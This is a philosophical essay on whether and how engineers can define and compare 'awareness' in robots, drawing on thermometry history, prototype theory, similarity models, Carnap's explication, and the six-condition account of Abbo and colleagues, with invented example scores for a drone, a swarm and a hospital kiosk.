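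Engineers took a similar approach to computers that know about themselves at an April 2004 workshop in Washington, sponsored by DARPA, the American military's research agency. In *Report on DARPA Workshop on Self-Aware Computer Systems*, Amir, Anderson and Chaudhri acknowledge that researchers were only beginning to understand what "self-aware" means, but they describe working systems that already had some features of self-awareness. A program called CASSIE had a term for itself and could report on its own actions. Another, KRAKEN, asked people questions to add to a store of knowledge. At first it kept no proper account of the conversation and could not recognise that its questions might be annoying. Its developers began to fix this by having it record what it and the user had said, in a form it could reason about.

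The clearest result came from the Meta-Cognitive Loop, a procedure in which a system watches for violations of its expectations, assesses what has gone wrong, and applies a remedy. Programs that learn from rewards tend to recover slowly when the rewards suddenly change. In one experiment, even a minimal version of the loop significantly improved their performance. This is progress on one part of self-awareness, whatever the whole turns out to be.

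The workshop report also proposes challenge problems in place of a finished theory. One is Kriegspiel, a form of chess in which players see only their own pieces and must work out where the opponent's are from a referee's announcements. Two Kriegspiel programs can play each other, and the better one will win more games. But its designers would still have to show that it won because of what it knew about its own knowledge rather than because it calculated faster.

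### Results that share a name

Using the term without defining it does well on some of the four requirements for comparison if engineers compare machines on the trait itself. Two robots that detect faults in their own joints can take the same test under a stated rule, and the one that detects more faults scores higher. Problems arise when the engineers call both results awareness and compare them with someone else's.

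A score for a kiosk's inner speech and a score for a drone's ability to anticipate events measure different attributes. No rule connects either score to awareness as a whole, and nobody has agreed how to rank them. As with robot B's spoken reports, nobody can judge whether the tests are fair without knowing what awareness includes. Adding more traits doesn't help while researchers disagree about which ones to include. Sanz and colleagues note that Aleksander identified five aspects of consciousness to build into machines, while Tani identified ten.

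The same problem affects results with the same name. Meertens and colleagues use "self-awareness" in a minimal sense, in which a system monitors and responds to its own physical states, as a robot does when it detects a loose joint and takes weight off it. Amir and colleagues note that many computers monitor their battery level, and do not think self-monitoring alone makes a system self-aware. They are interested in systems that can reason with a full model of themselves, including their history, abilities and goals. They borrow an example from the computer scientist John McCarthy, who pointed out that a fish cannot review its past swimming to swim better, take lessons from a more experienced fish, or contemplate designing a better one. A swimming robot that was self-aware in this fuller sense could do all three, but the robot that detects a loose joint might not be able to do any of them.

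Psychologists call this the jingle fallacy, the mistake of assuming that two measures with the same name measure the same thing. The jangle fallacy is the reverse, assuming that two measures differ because their names do. Elson, Hussey and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes*, searched a database of psychological tests and found 19 different tests called "theory of planned behavior questionnaire", 15 called "job satisfaction scale" and 11 called "self-efficacy scale". Researchers also alter a test and keep its name, for example by dropping questions or changing how they add up the score. Robotics laboratories could make the same mistake if one gave its robot ten seconds to react to a loose joint, another gave thirty, and both reported their conclusions in the same words.

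The title of that paper comes from an old joke that psychologists treat other people's theories like toothbrushes, because no self-respecting person wants to use anyone else's. The psychologist Walter Mischel repeated it in 2008 in *The Toothbrush Problem*, in APS Observer, and credited it to someone whose name he had forgotten. He said that psychologists sometimes rename existing ideas, whereas nobody renamed DNA "QNA" after its structure was discovered. He blamed careers more than vanity. Young researchers learn that they need a distinctive idea of their own to get a permanent job, and journals and funders reward novelty too.

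Sanz and colleagues mention the toothbrush problem, researchers' reluctance to use each other's theories, as an obstacle to agreement on a theory of awareness. The European Innovation Council may have made it worse by requiring every proposal to offer a new concept of awareness. Leaving the word undefined makes the problem harder to notice, since eight teams can each use their own concept and appear to share one.

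Iliescu, Greiff and colleagues (2024) defend having many measures in *Proliferation of measures contributes to advancing psychological science*. They argue that a test has to suit its purpose and the people who take it, and that one label can cover several theories. Psychopathy, for example, has many measures because psychologists have many theories of it. Having many measures can also be informative. The many tests of general mental ability give largely similar results, which is good evidence that they measure something in common.

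Awareness researchers could hope for similar agreement between their tests, but this can only be seen when the same people take several of them. A robot built to show inner speech may be unable to attempt a mirror self-recognition test. Until engineers run different tests on the same machines, the number of tests is not evidence for or against a common attribute. Elson et al. and Iliescu et al. both favour an open repository of tests, which would at least let one laboratory try another's.

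### Thermometers before a theory of heat

The history of the thermometer is the strongest reply to these objections, because people measured temperature, and got better at it, long before they had a settled theory of what it was. NYU's lecture notes, *Inventing Temperature*, summarise the philosopher Hasok Chang's book on this history.

In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each maker of thermometers kept his own standard "without any agreement or reference to one another". Makers needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature, so that they could mark the same number on every instrument. They tried the first night frost, melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory, and the hottest water that a person could bear to hold a hand in. Even the boiling point of water varied. It changes with air pressure, so a committee set up by the Royal Society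 of London in 1776 recommended a standard pressure. It also depends on the air in the water. The Swiss scientist Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to get the air out, and the water then did not boil until it reached 112.2°C.

Thermometer makers had no finished theory from which to work out which of these points were really fixed. They began with the sensation of hot and cold. Then they made thermoscopes, which show that one thing is hotter than another but do not give a number. People trusted thermoscopes because they mostly agreed with sensation, but thermoscopes could also correct it. If you put one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then move both to lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermoscope shows that it is all at the same temperature. Numbered thermometers later improved on thermoscopes in the same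 way. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. As The HPS Podcast summarizes it, inquirers start from an imperfect position and use their results to correct it.

The hardest step was to decide which numbered thermometer to trust. Makers could mark 0 and 100 on thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water, but the instruments disagreed in between. When the mercury read 50, the alcohol read 44 and the water 26. Nobody could settle the matter by looking up the true temperature, because they needed a thermometer to find it. Chang describes the general problem as follows. We want to know a quantity X that we cannot observe, so we infer it from something we can observe, Y, with a rule

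X = f(Y)

To check the rule, we would need to know X already.

De Luc tried to get around this by mixing measured amounts of hot and cold water and calculating the temperature the mixture should have. Mercury thermometers came closest to the calculated temperature. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree it warms, and the chemist John Dalton disputed that assumption based on a different theory of heat.

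In the 1840s, the French scientist Henri Victor Regnault found a test that did not depend on such theories. According to the NYU notes, he required only that thermometers of the same type agree under the same conditions, which he called comparability. Mercury thermometers failed because their readings depended on the glass. When an air thermometer read 350°C, one mercury thermometer read 360.5°C and another, made with different glass, read 354°C. Two air thermometers with different air densities never differed by more than 0.29 degrees, up to about 340°C. Regnault chose air thermometers for high temperatures. He had shown that mercury could not be relied on, but not that air thermometers gave the true temperature, since instruments can agree and all be wrong.

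Defenders of the pragmatic approach can fairly say that Regnault did not wait for a definition, but he and his predecessors had several things that awareness researchers lack.

Thermometer makers started from a rough order that nobody disputed, in which fire is hotter than snow. People asked to rank a thermostat, a drone and a kiosk by awareness might not even agree that the thermostat belongs on the list. Thermometer makers also had fixed points that could be reproduced in different cities. These were good enough to work with, though imperfect and partly a matter of luck. The temperature of steam, for example, looked constant only because ordinary air contains enough dust for steam to condense on. In robotics, a fixed point might be a standard robot and a standard task, with general agreement on how much awareness success requires. Any laboratory could set up the robot and the task, but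 there is no such agreement.

Regnault could also compare two thermometers by putting them in the same bath. Comparing awareness tests this way would require a machine that can attempt all of them. No existing machine can attempt both the joint test and the inner speech test, so someone would have to build one.

Regnault's method rests on a more basic assumption, that a real physical property has no more than one value in any given situation. So when two thermometers disagree, at least one of them is wrong. If Sloman is right, the assumption does not hold for awareness. A test of inner speech and a test of fault detection could give the same robot opposite results and both be correct, because they concern different capabilities. Engineers could not then improve the tests by making them agree. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* (2018), an abstract for a philosophy conference, accepts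 much of Chang's account but similarly argues that the meaning of quality of life, unlike that of temperature, cannot be standardised.

Nobody knows yet whether awareness is more like temperature or more like quality of life, and trying to make tests agree is one way to find out. Thermometer makers argued in detail about how to measure temperature before they had a theory of it. An engineer who follows their example can leave awareness undefined but still has to publish a test, say what counts as a high score, and find out whether other laboratories get the same result. A laboratory that calls its robot aware without doing any of this cannot cite thermometry as a precedent.

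### What the public hears

Engineers may do no harm by leaving "aware" undefined if they share a rough idea of what it means. But other readers may take it to mean "conscious". Sanz and colleagues recall that when well-known figures in AI suggested that current systems might be reaching consciousness, people thought of Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films that becomes aware and tries to kill humanity.

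Meertens and colleagues cite earlier work by one of them, the philosopher Ophelia Deroy, for the concern that merely discussing whether machines might be conscious could influence public opinion. They prefer "awareness" partly because it is an ordinary word that the public and legislators can understand. But because the word is ordinary, readers will supply their own meaning if engineers leave it undefined.

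The evidence that the public already sees machines as conscious is mixed. In Colombatto and Fleming's survey, people who used language models more were readier to attribute experiences to them, but most participants would not describe a model as even "somewhat" having experiences. Participants also tended to overestimate how willing others would be to call AI conscious. A company deciding how to advertise a robot may make the same mistake about its customers.

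These results concern experience and do not show whether people react differently to a machine described as "aware" than to one described as "conscious". Researchers could test Deroy's concern about terminology directly by describing the same hospital kiosk to different groups as "aware", "conscious" or "able to notice when a patient is confused", then asking each group how much they would trust it and whether they think it can feel anything.

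If the kiosk's makers define "aware", they can cite the definition when a newspaper reports that their machine has feelings. Without a definition, they can deny that they meant consciousness but cannot say what they did mean. Defining the term would not fully solve the problem, because few patients will read the paper in which the definition appears. The makers could avoid the problem by following Sloman's advice and advertising only the particular capability, such as "notices when a patient is confused", though this may attract less attention than calling the kiosk aware.

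## Starting from a prototype of an aware robot

Engineers who cannot define awareness can start from a prototype, or model case, of it. A team might picture a rescue robot that finds its way through a collapsed building, notices when rubble has damaged it and looks for survivors. The team would then ask how closely a drone or a hospital kiosk resembles that robot.

Family resemblance, research on typical members of categories, and definition by example all bear on this approach. They are easy to confuse because each concerns words we use without a strict definition. But the research on typical members and definition by example both rely on clear cases, while family resemblance does not need a central case.

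### Family resemblance

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asks what all games have in common. Many have winners and losers, but a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it neither wins nor loses. Chess and tennis take different kinds of skill, and ring-a-ring-a-roses has little in common with either except that it is amusing. Wittgenstein found only overlapping similarities, which he compared to those among members of a family, who may share a build, an eye colour or a way of walking. He also compared the concept of number to a thread, whose strength comes from many overlapping fibres rather than from a single fibre running its whole length.

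Awareness may have the same structure. The hospital kiosk and a self-driving car both estimate what people intend. The car and the mapping drone both keep track of obstacles, the drone and the warehouse swarm both locate objects, and the swarm and a robot with a loose joint both detect their own faults. The kiosk and the robot with the loose joint may have almost nothing in common, but this series of similarities connects them. This could explain how eight European projects came to use the same word without a shared definition.

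Wittgenstein's account does not give engineers a way to rank the machines, because no one game is the standard against which the others' likeness could be measured. He accepted that the concept of a game has blurred edges. He wrote that we can draw a boundary for a special purpose but do not need one to use the word, just as people could measure in paces before anybody fixed the pace at 75 cm.

Gemel (2013), in *Kognitywna teoria prototypu*, shows that if sharing a feature with one member were enough to join a category, people would count as birds. Bats fly, as most birds do, rats have fur like bats, dogs have tails like rats, and people bear live young like dogs. An engineer could move in much the same way from calling a rescue robot aware to calling a thermostat aware.

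However, Wittgenstein was describing how people use words and did not propose such a rule. Al Zoubi argues that Wittgenstein did not regard likeness as the only relation that justifies using one word for different things. Anyone who wants to measure awareness by likeness must therefore add a central case, which Wittgenstein did not supply.

### Typical members of a category

Psychologists have found central cases in everyday categories. For example, most people think a chair is a better example of furniture than a radio. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) tested whether Wittgenstein's idea could explain why.

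Rosch and Mervis used 20 items from each of six categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing). Other people had already rated how well each item fitted their idea of its category. Rosch and Mervis then asked each of 400 psychology students to list the attributes of six items, with a minute and a half per item. An attribute's weight was the number of items in the category that had it, from 1 to 20. An item's family resemblance score was the sum of its attributes' weights. For example, a chair with only two attributes, one found in 12 items of furniture and the other in five, would score 17.

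The items with the highest scores were usually those people had rated most typical. The correlation between the two rankings was lowest for vegetables (0.84) and highest for weapons (0.94). Rosch and Mervis also found that typical items were less likely to belong to other categories. They found a similar link between typicality and shared attributes in pictures of cars, chairs, lamps and other objects.

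Four categories had only one attribute that applied to all 20 items, and two had none. Even so, people who heard about the experiment generally felt sure that the members of a category had many things in common. Rosch and Mervis suggest that these people were thinking of the best examples. The five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes, while the five least typical shared two. Engineers could make the same mistake if the phrase "aware robot" makes them all picture a machine that walks and talks.

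Rosch and Mervis added up the weights, which assumes that the difference between an attribute shared by 18 items and one shared by 19 matters as much as the difference between an attribute that one item has and one that two items have. They doubted this assumption, so they repeated the calculation with the natural logarithms of the weights, which makes differences between large numbers count for less. The correlations barely changed, so the result did not depend on the assumption.

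The same experiment would be hard to do with aware machines. Rosch and Mervis started with categories whose members they could list, and the weights depended on the list. Engineers would have to decide which machines are aware before they could calculate which is the most typical. If they listed 50 drones and one kiosk, mapping would get a large weight simply because the list contained so many drones.

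Typicality also differs from degree. In the ratings that Rosch and Mervis used, a bicycle ranked just above an aeroplane as an example of a vehicle, though an aeroplane carries more people and takes them further. Similarly, a machine that was far more aware than any other might be a very untypical example of an aware machine.

People agree least about borderline cases, which are the ones engineers most need to compare. In *Natural categories* (1978), 30 students decided whether each of 540 items belonged to a category, then did so again in a second session. They agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, but they disagreed about items in between, such as bookends, and often changed their own answers between sessions. When judged against a prototype of an aware robot, a drone or a kiosk is probably a borderline case, as bookends are for furniture.

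### Defining awareness by example

An engineer could also explain awareness by giving examples and counterexamples. *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage* (Schwitzgebel, 2016) uses this method for the felt side of consciousness. It compares the method to explaining that "furniture" means tables, chairs, desks, lamps and so on, but not pictures, doors or sinks. A listener who has understood will count a dresser as furniture but not a ballpoint pen.

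Schwitzgebel defines consciousness as the most obvious thing that his positive examples have and his negative examples lack. The positive examples include seeing a page, imagining the Eiffel Tower, feeling sudden fear on the road and dreaming. The negative examples include the growth of fingernails and knowing that six times four is twenty-four while not thinking about it. This definition lets him avoid taking a position on questions that other philosophers dispute, such as whether consciousness is physical.

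The method works only if the examples suggest one obvious category to the audience. It would fail if they had nothing important in common. In an earlier blog post, *Defining "Consciousness"* (2008), Schwitzgebel warned that it would also fail if there were many borderline cases.

Awareness in engineering may not meet these conditions. Suppose a team gives an alert pilot and an imagined rescue robot as positive examples, and a thermostat and a parked car as negative ones. A researcher on METATOOL, the European project on tool-using robots, could conclude that "aware" means able to monitor one's own uncertainty. A researcher on SymAware, which works on drones and self-driving vehicles, could conclude that it means able to predict what others will do. Both meanings fit the examples, because the pilot and the rescue robot can do both things and the thermostat and the car can do neither. More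 examples might separate the two meanings, but the researchers would have to agree on which ones to add.

Schwitzgebel deliberately leaves hard cases, such as whether snails are conscious, for further inquiry to decide. That is sensible for a philosopher introducing a topic, but it does not help someone who has to choose between a drone and a kiosk. Reducing Suffering's *Dissolving Confusion about Consciousness* compares asking whether a digital mind is really conscious to asking whether a rock that people eat on is really a table, a question we could not answer by looking at more tables.

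### From an exemplar to a score

To get a number, the engineer has to choose an exemplar, list its features, decide how much each feature counts and score other systems on them. The following example is invented. It uses four features, and each machine gets a score from 0 (no ability) to 1 (full ability) on each of them. The likeness L of a machine to the exemplar is the weighted sum

L = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄

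where each x is the machine's score on a feature and each w is the weight of that feature. The weights add up to 1, so a machine with full marks on everything has a likeness of 1.

One team chooses a rescue robot as its exemplar and gives the most weight to mapping and fault monitoring. Another chooses a care robot for patients and gives the most weight to tracking people and explaining decisions. Both exemplars have all four abilities in full and differ only in which ones matter most.

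| Feature | Drone | Swarm | Kiosk | Weight for rescue robot | Weight for care robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Fault monitoring | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Tracking people | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Explaining decisions | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| **Likeness to rescue robot** | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.27 | | |
| **Likeness to care robot** | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.63 | | |

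For example, the drone's likeness to the rescue robot is

(0.4 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 0.3) + (0.1 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.50

The team that uses the rescue robot as its exemplar ranks the swarm first, the drone second and the kiosk last. The team that uses the care robot reverses this order, although the machines and test results are the same.

Even if two engineers agree on the exemplar, they could easily weight its features differently without noticing, and a small difference can change the order. Suppose another engineer also chooses the rescue robot but gives mapping slightly more weight, 0.45 against 0.35 for fault monitoring. The drone now scores 0.53 and the swarm 0.515, so they change places.

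Equal weights also favor some machines over others. If every feature counts for 0.25, the drone and the swarm tie at 0.35 and the kiosk leads with 0.45. The kiosk benefits because two of the four features concern dealing with people. If the engineer had split mapping into two features, "finding obstacles" and "knowing one's own position", a machine that was good at mapping would have benefited instead.

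### What counts against a likeness

The weighted sum counts only what a machine shares with the exemplar. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, proposed a more general formula, the contrast model, which also subtracts differences:

S(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A)

Here a is the machine, b is the exemplar, and A and B are their sets of features. A ∩ B contains the features they share, A − B contains those only the machine has, and B − A contains those only the exemplar has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ (theta), α (alpha) and β (beta) set how much the shared and unshared features count.

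The weighted sum above is a simple case of this model, in which θ is 1 and α and β are 0, so only shared features count. If f uses the team's weights and a partial ability counts as a partly shared feature, the drone again scores 0.50 against the rescue robot.

The other settings can produce surprising results. Suppose the swarm can combine what all its members see into one picture, which the rescue robot cannot do because it has only one body. Let this extra feature have a prominence of 0.1, and set α to 0.5. The swarm's score becomes

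0.53 − (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.48

which is lower than the drone's 0.50. The swarm has lost its lead because it has an ability that the exemplar lacks, even though many people would call that ability a further kind of awareness. Setting α to 0 avoids the penalty, but then the extra ability earns nothing. In both cases a machine can do no better than match the exemplar, so the score cannot show that a machine is more aware than the model case.

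The direction of the comparison can also matter. Tversky found that people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea, which he explained by China's greater prominence. In the formula, swapping a and b changes the result whenever α and β differ and one thing's unshared features are more prominent than the other's. An engineer who publishes a likeness score therefore has to say which machine was the standard.

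Tversky proved that if judgements of similarity meet five conditions, some version of his formula reproduces their order and gives a scale on which equal differences have a meaning. But he did not give a single correct set of values for θ, α and β, and he meant the model to describe how people judge similarity, not how they should. An engineer who picks the values has not shown that the conditions hold, so the difference of 0.03 between the drone's and the swarm's scores may mean very little.

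### Goodman's objection to likeness

The reversal in the table fits an argument by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In a 1970 essay, published in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020), he attacked philosophers' reliance on likeness. He argued that any two things are alike in some way, so we learn nothing from calling them similar until we know in what respect.

Counting shared properties does not solve the problem. Goodman treats a property as membership of a class, and any collection of things can be a class. If only the drone, the swarm and the kiosk existed, any two of them would belong together to two classes, one containing just those two and one containing all three. In a world of n things, every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² properties of this kind, so no pair is more alike than any other.

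We could count only the important properties, but which ones are important depends on who is comparing. Goodman gives the example of luggage at an airport. A bystander may group the bags by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by destination. The rescue team and the care team disagree in the same way, and neither is wrong.

Even with a fixed list of features, people's judgements of similarity depend on what else is being compared. Tversky asked people which of three countries was most like Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, only 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. He explained that people first group the countries, then give more weight to the features that distinguish the groups. Judges comparing a drone with a rescue robot might therefore change their answer if someone added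 a chatbot to the comparison.

Deciding whether two machines have the same feature can also require a judgement of likeness. *On the similarity of features* argues against Tversky that we identify features by noticing similarities, so nobody can fix them in advance and independently of context. In the invented table, the swarm scores 0.8 for fault monitoring and the drone scores 0.3. If the swarm notices that one of its robots has stopped moving while the drone notices a weak rotor, whoever scored both under fault monitoring has already judged these to be the same ability.

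Goodman's argument shows that a prototype alone cannot settle which machine is more aware, because the answer depends largely on which respects we choose to compare. He accepts that likeness can still be clear enough to be useful in ordinary situations, where people know what matters.

### Human traits in the exemplar

People who imagine an aware robot are likely to start from humans, the aware beings they know best. Schwitzgebel's positive examples are also all human experiences, but this does little harm to his argument because he can leave open whether snails are aware. A scoring formula can't leave such cases open, and a machine loses points for lacking any human trait the exemplar has, even if the trait has nothing to do with awareness.

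The invented features favour machines that deal with people. The swarm scores 0 for tracking people, although it might track boxes very well. If the team added speech and a single body to the list, the swarm would lose more points even though it would still have the same information about the warehouse. An ant colony would be a better exemplar for judging the swarm, but it would suit the kiosk less well.

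In Gemel's account, some defenders of prototype theory accept that features depend partly on how people perceive and use things, not only on the things themselves. This is reasonable for furniture, which people make for their own use, but less so for a swarm, because we want to know what information the swarm has, not how easily we recognise it.

A superficial likeness could also outweigh a real one. Gemel imagines a perfect artificial copy of a sparrow. It would share more features with a typical bird than a penguin does, but he classes it as a human product, not a bird. The sparrow case is arguable, but a kiosk shows the problem more clearly. A kiosk that plays a recording of "I can see that you are in pain" whenever a patient stops typing might look more like the care robot than a silent machine that detects the patient's distress and calls a nurse.

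Gemel thinks the obvious solution is to give some features more weight because they are essential, but he objects that this brings back the kind of definition prototype theory was supposed to replace. Engineers who required the kiosk to actually detect pain, whatever else it had in common with the care robot, would face the same objection.

### No agreed exemplar

Engineers also lack a robot that everyone accepts as aware. The European Innovation Council states in its call that no truly aware artificial system exists yet, and ICAART's call for papers describes a growing debate over whether AI systems can become aware. A team could choose an existing robot as its prototype, but critics who do not think that robot is aware would have no reason to care whether other robots resemble it.

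An imaginary robot avoids that dispute, but nobody can test it, so its designers have to decide what it can do. Two teams reading the same description may therefore picture different machines, and may not notice until they disagree about a score.

The problem is less serious in some other fields, such as colour. Rosch and Mervis suggest that certain shades may stand out to people before they learn the colour words, probably because of how the body works, so the category can form around those shades. They believe that people form the prototypes of most other categories from the members they have met. Nobody has met a range of undisputed aware robots, so engineers who start with a prototype are choosing it before they have the members to form it from.

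### Agreeing on an exemplar by convention

A community of engineers could choose a prototype. Rescue services, for example, might agree on a particular robot, a list of its features, a weight for each feature and a test for each ability. They wouldn't have to claim to have found the true meaning of awareness. Wittgenstein allows people to draw such boundaries for a special purpose, and defining a pace as 75 cm is useful even though nobody discovered that a pace is really that long.

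A convention adds a public rule to resemblance. Two laboratories that apply the rule to the same drone should both get 0.50, and if they do not, they can look for the mistake. The convention also partly answers Goodman's objection, because it specifies in which respects machines have to be alike. This may be enough for a rescue service that buys drones.

But the agreement does not show that the features belong to one attribute or that the weights are right. Care providers could follow a different convention just as consistently, and the reversal in the table would remain. The two communities would need to call their results "likeness to the rescue robot" and "likeness to the care robot" rather than "awareness".

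Goodman would add that the exemplar is now unnecessary. He argues that once we say in what respect two things are alike, the word "similar" adds nothing. To say that two discs are similar in being red is to say that both are red. The rescue robot helped the community choose the weights, but the published weights now define the score. Anyone can calculate the drone's 0.50 from those weights and its test results without looking at the robot.

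### Reference samples as anchors

The Mohs scale of mineral hardness still depends on its exemplars, ten reference minerals from talc at 1 to diamond at 10. If an unknown stone scratches fluorite (4) but is scratched by apatite (5), its hardness is between 4 and 5. Mineralogists can make this comparison without listing fluorite's features or deciding how much its colour should count.

The reference minerals let us compare stones by a physical test that anyone can repeat, not only by resemblance. A stone that looks exactly like diamond may still fail to scratch corundum, which has a hardness of 9 on the Mohs scale. The scale is only ordinal, but we can still use it to tell which of two stones is harder.

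Roboticists could build a similar scale for a single ability. A laboratory might keep three reference robots and test how well they map a series of increasingly confusing buildings. If a new drone could map a building that the second robot could not, but failed to map one that the third could, it would rank between them.

The Mohs scale works because one test, scratching, applies to every pair of minerals and puts them in a consistent order. Nobody has found such a test for awareness as a whole. The drone and the kiosk each do better than the other at something, so ranking them again requires choosing weights.

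Wittgenstein raises two further difficulties with samples. A piece of pure green card can stand for that exact shade or for everything greenish, depending on how people use it. A rescue robot could similarly stand for good mapping, for resilience or for concern about survivors, so the laboratory also needs instructions for using it as a sample. He also points out that a sample can change colour. A robot changes whenever someone updates its software, so a laboratory using one as a standard would have to preserve the version it had tested.

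### A shared mechanism

The most ambitious reply is that the features of an aware robot may occur together for a reason. The philosopher Richard Boyd argued that some natural kinds, including biological species, are clusters of properties that tend to occur together because of underlying mechanisms. An individual can lack some of these properties and still belong to the kind. A tiger without stripes is still a tiger, and common ancestry and interbreeding explain why most tigers have stripes.

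If something similar were true of awareness, the list of features would not depend only on what a team found important. Suppose mapping, fault monitoring and tracking people all relied on a single internal model of the robot and its surroundings. Damaging that model should then weaken all three abilities, and improving it should strengthen them. Engineers could test both predictions. They could also leave out human traits unrelated to the model, such as a pleasant voice, and distinguish a kiosk that detects pain from one that only plays a recording.

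A mechanism would therefore explain the resemblance and give scientists a reason to expect that a machine with some of the features will have others. Quine (1969) wrote that the general notion of similarity, or of a kind, has a "dubious scientific standing". A known mechanism would give this particular similarity a stronger scientific basis, because scientists could investigate what produces it.

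No one has shown that awareness has such a mechanism. Crick and Koch assumed one, or a few, behind the different aspects of consciousness, while Sloman expected many separate capabilities. Robots may be less likely than animals to have a single mechanism, because a designer can install a mapping program and a speech program that share nothing. If real machines scored like those in the table, where high marks for mapping often accompany low marks for tracking people, this would count against a common cause.

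The rescue robot might help engineers find the mechanism, just as familiar tigers helped biologists learn about the species. But once engineers knew how the mechanism worked, they could look for it directly in the swarm and would no longer need to judge whether the swarm was aware by its similarity to a rescue robot.

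## Defining awareness by necessary conditions or by a theory

The definitional approach requires someone to decide what a machine must have or do to count as aware, but it does not need a model case. Two papers from the 2024 conference in Rome take this approach. Abbo and colleagues list six conditions that an aware machine must meet. Sanz and colleagues want a scientific theory of awareness and offer a one-line definition as a start.

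### Replacing a vague term with an exact one

In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a method for this kind of work, which he called explication. It replaces an inexact concept, the explicandum, with a more exact one, the explicatum. According to *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Carnap, the first step is to clarify which use of the old word to make more exact. For instance, the logician Alfred Tarski defined "true" as it applies to sentences, not as in "a true friend". Similarly, an engineer might explain that by "awareness" she means awareness of obstacles, not being awake.

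The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives the example of "planet". Astronomers had discovered objects similar to the nine known planets but had no binding definition for deciding whether these were planets too. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union decided that a planet orbits the Sun, has enough mass to be nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. This definition excluded Pluto but kept the other eight planets.

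Carnap proposed four criteria for judging an explicatum, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Similarity: people can use the new concept where they intended to use the old one. Some differences are acceptable. Biologists stopped classing whales as fish, although the everyday word had covered them.
- Exactness: clear rules govern its use.
- Fruitfulness: it helps researchers to state general laws or to connect their subject with established theories.
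- Simplicity: it is as simple as the other three criteria allow.

An explicatum can be better or worse for a purpose, but it cannot be the one correct replacement, and a single vague word may need several. Carnap's own work on evidence shows why. When scientists say that evidence E confirms a hypothesis H, they may mean that H is now likely to be true:

P(H | E) > t

where t is some threshold. Or they may mean that E has made H more likely than it was before:

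P(H | E) > P(H)

Suppose a strange noise raises the probability that a drone has a faulty rotor from 1% to 10%. The noise confirms the fault in the second sense, but not in the first if the threshold is 50%. Carl Hempel had shown that several plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap traced this absurd result to assumptions that mixed the two senses. Engineers who argue about whether a drone is aware may also be mixing different senses of "aware".

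The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. A funder who asks which robot is aware and receives a report on six technical conditions could make the same complaint. Carnap replied that many such problems arise from imprecise ordinary language and disappear when someone restates them exactly. This is a good answer if the funder's question was confused. But Strawson also argued that anyone who proposes a new concept has to show how it relates to the old one, and the funder can still reasonably ask for that.

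### Six conditions for being aware of something

Abbo and colleagues always specify what a machine is aware of, which they write as X. They do this partly because no one can yet build a machine that is aware of everything. In the table, X is a patient's confusion for the hospital kiosk and a pillar for the mapping drone. The last two columns describe what each machine would have to do.

| Condition | What it requires | Kiosk | Drone |
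|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Obtaining data about X, recalling it and using it to predict | Hears the patient, remembers her earlier answers and predicts which question will be hard for her | Measures distances, stores a map and predicts how close a turn will bring it to the pillar |
| Attention | Concentrating on X and filtering out distractions | Follows this patient's voice in a noisy hall | Concentrates on readings from the pillar as it approaches |
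| Integration | Combining the data into a model of X | Puts together a long pause, a frown and a repeated question | Combines many readings into one obstacle |
| Action | Changing its own behaviour or its surroundings in response to X | Rewords the question or calls a nurse | Steers around the pillar |
| Coherence | Deciding consistently, both during a task and over time | Gives similar help to patients who show similar signs | Doesn't keep switching between passing on the left and on the right |
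| Explainability | Justifying decisions about X with verifiable data | Shows which signs led it to reword the question | Reports which readings made it turn |

An ordinary check-in kiosk fails the first condition, access. It receives what a patient types but not her voice or face, so it cannot tell a confused patient from a slow typist. A camera and a microphone would provide access, but their data might conflict. If the patient smiles while her voice trembles, the kiosk must combine the two signals into one judgement to meet the integration condition.

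The drone does better, since an ordinary mapping program with a route planner already provides access, integration and action. Attention is harder because, according to Abbo and colleagues, the machine must have the data, set it aside and be able to return to it. Their example is a self-driving car that can ignore a vehicle several hundred metres behind it until that vehicle switches on police lights. Designers cannot meet the condition merely by keeping irrelevant data away from the machine, as when a car's navigation system never receives the name of the radio station. A drone that gives every reading the same weight fails the attention condition, even if it maps the pillar perfectly.

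Coherence depends on memory, because Abbo and colleagues require consistency with previous actions as well as current ones. A drone that erases its map after each flight may steer steadily past the pillar today, but it cannot compare this decision with yesterday's, so it meets only half of the condition.

### Whether an aware machine must explain itself

Abbo and colleagues expect readers to doubt that action and explainability are necessary. They defend the requirement for action with the case of a person who cannot move at all. We would still consider him aware as long as his thoughts changed in response to what happened around him, but not if we were certain they did not. Abbo and colleagues therefore accept a change in a machine's internal behaviour as action.

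Their defence of explainability is weaker. They argue that a machine that cannot explain itself is harder for people to understand and trust. That is a good reason to want explanations from a self-driving car, whose passengers and regulators may need to know why it overrode a human driver, but it does not concern what the car knows about the road.

They also write that "only a truly aware system can provide such an explanation". If this is true, a machine that explains its decisions must be aware, but it could be aware without explaining anything.

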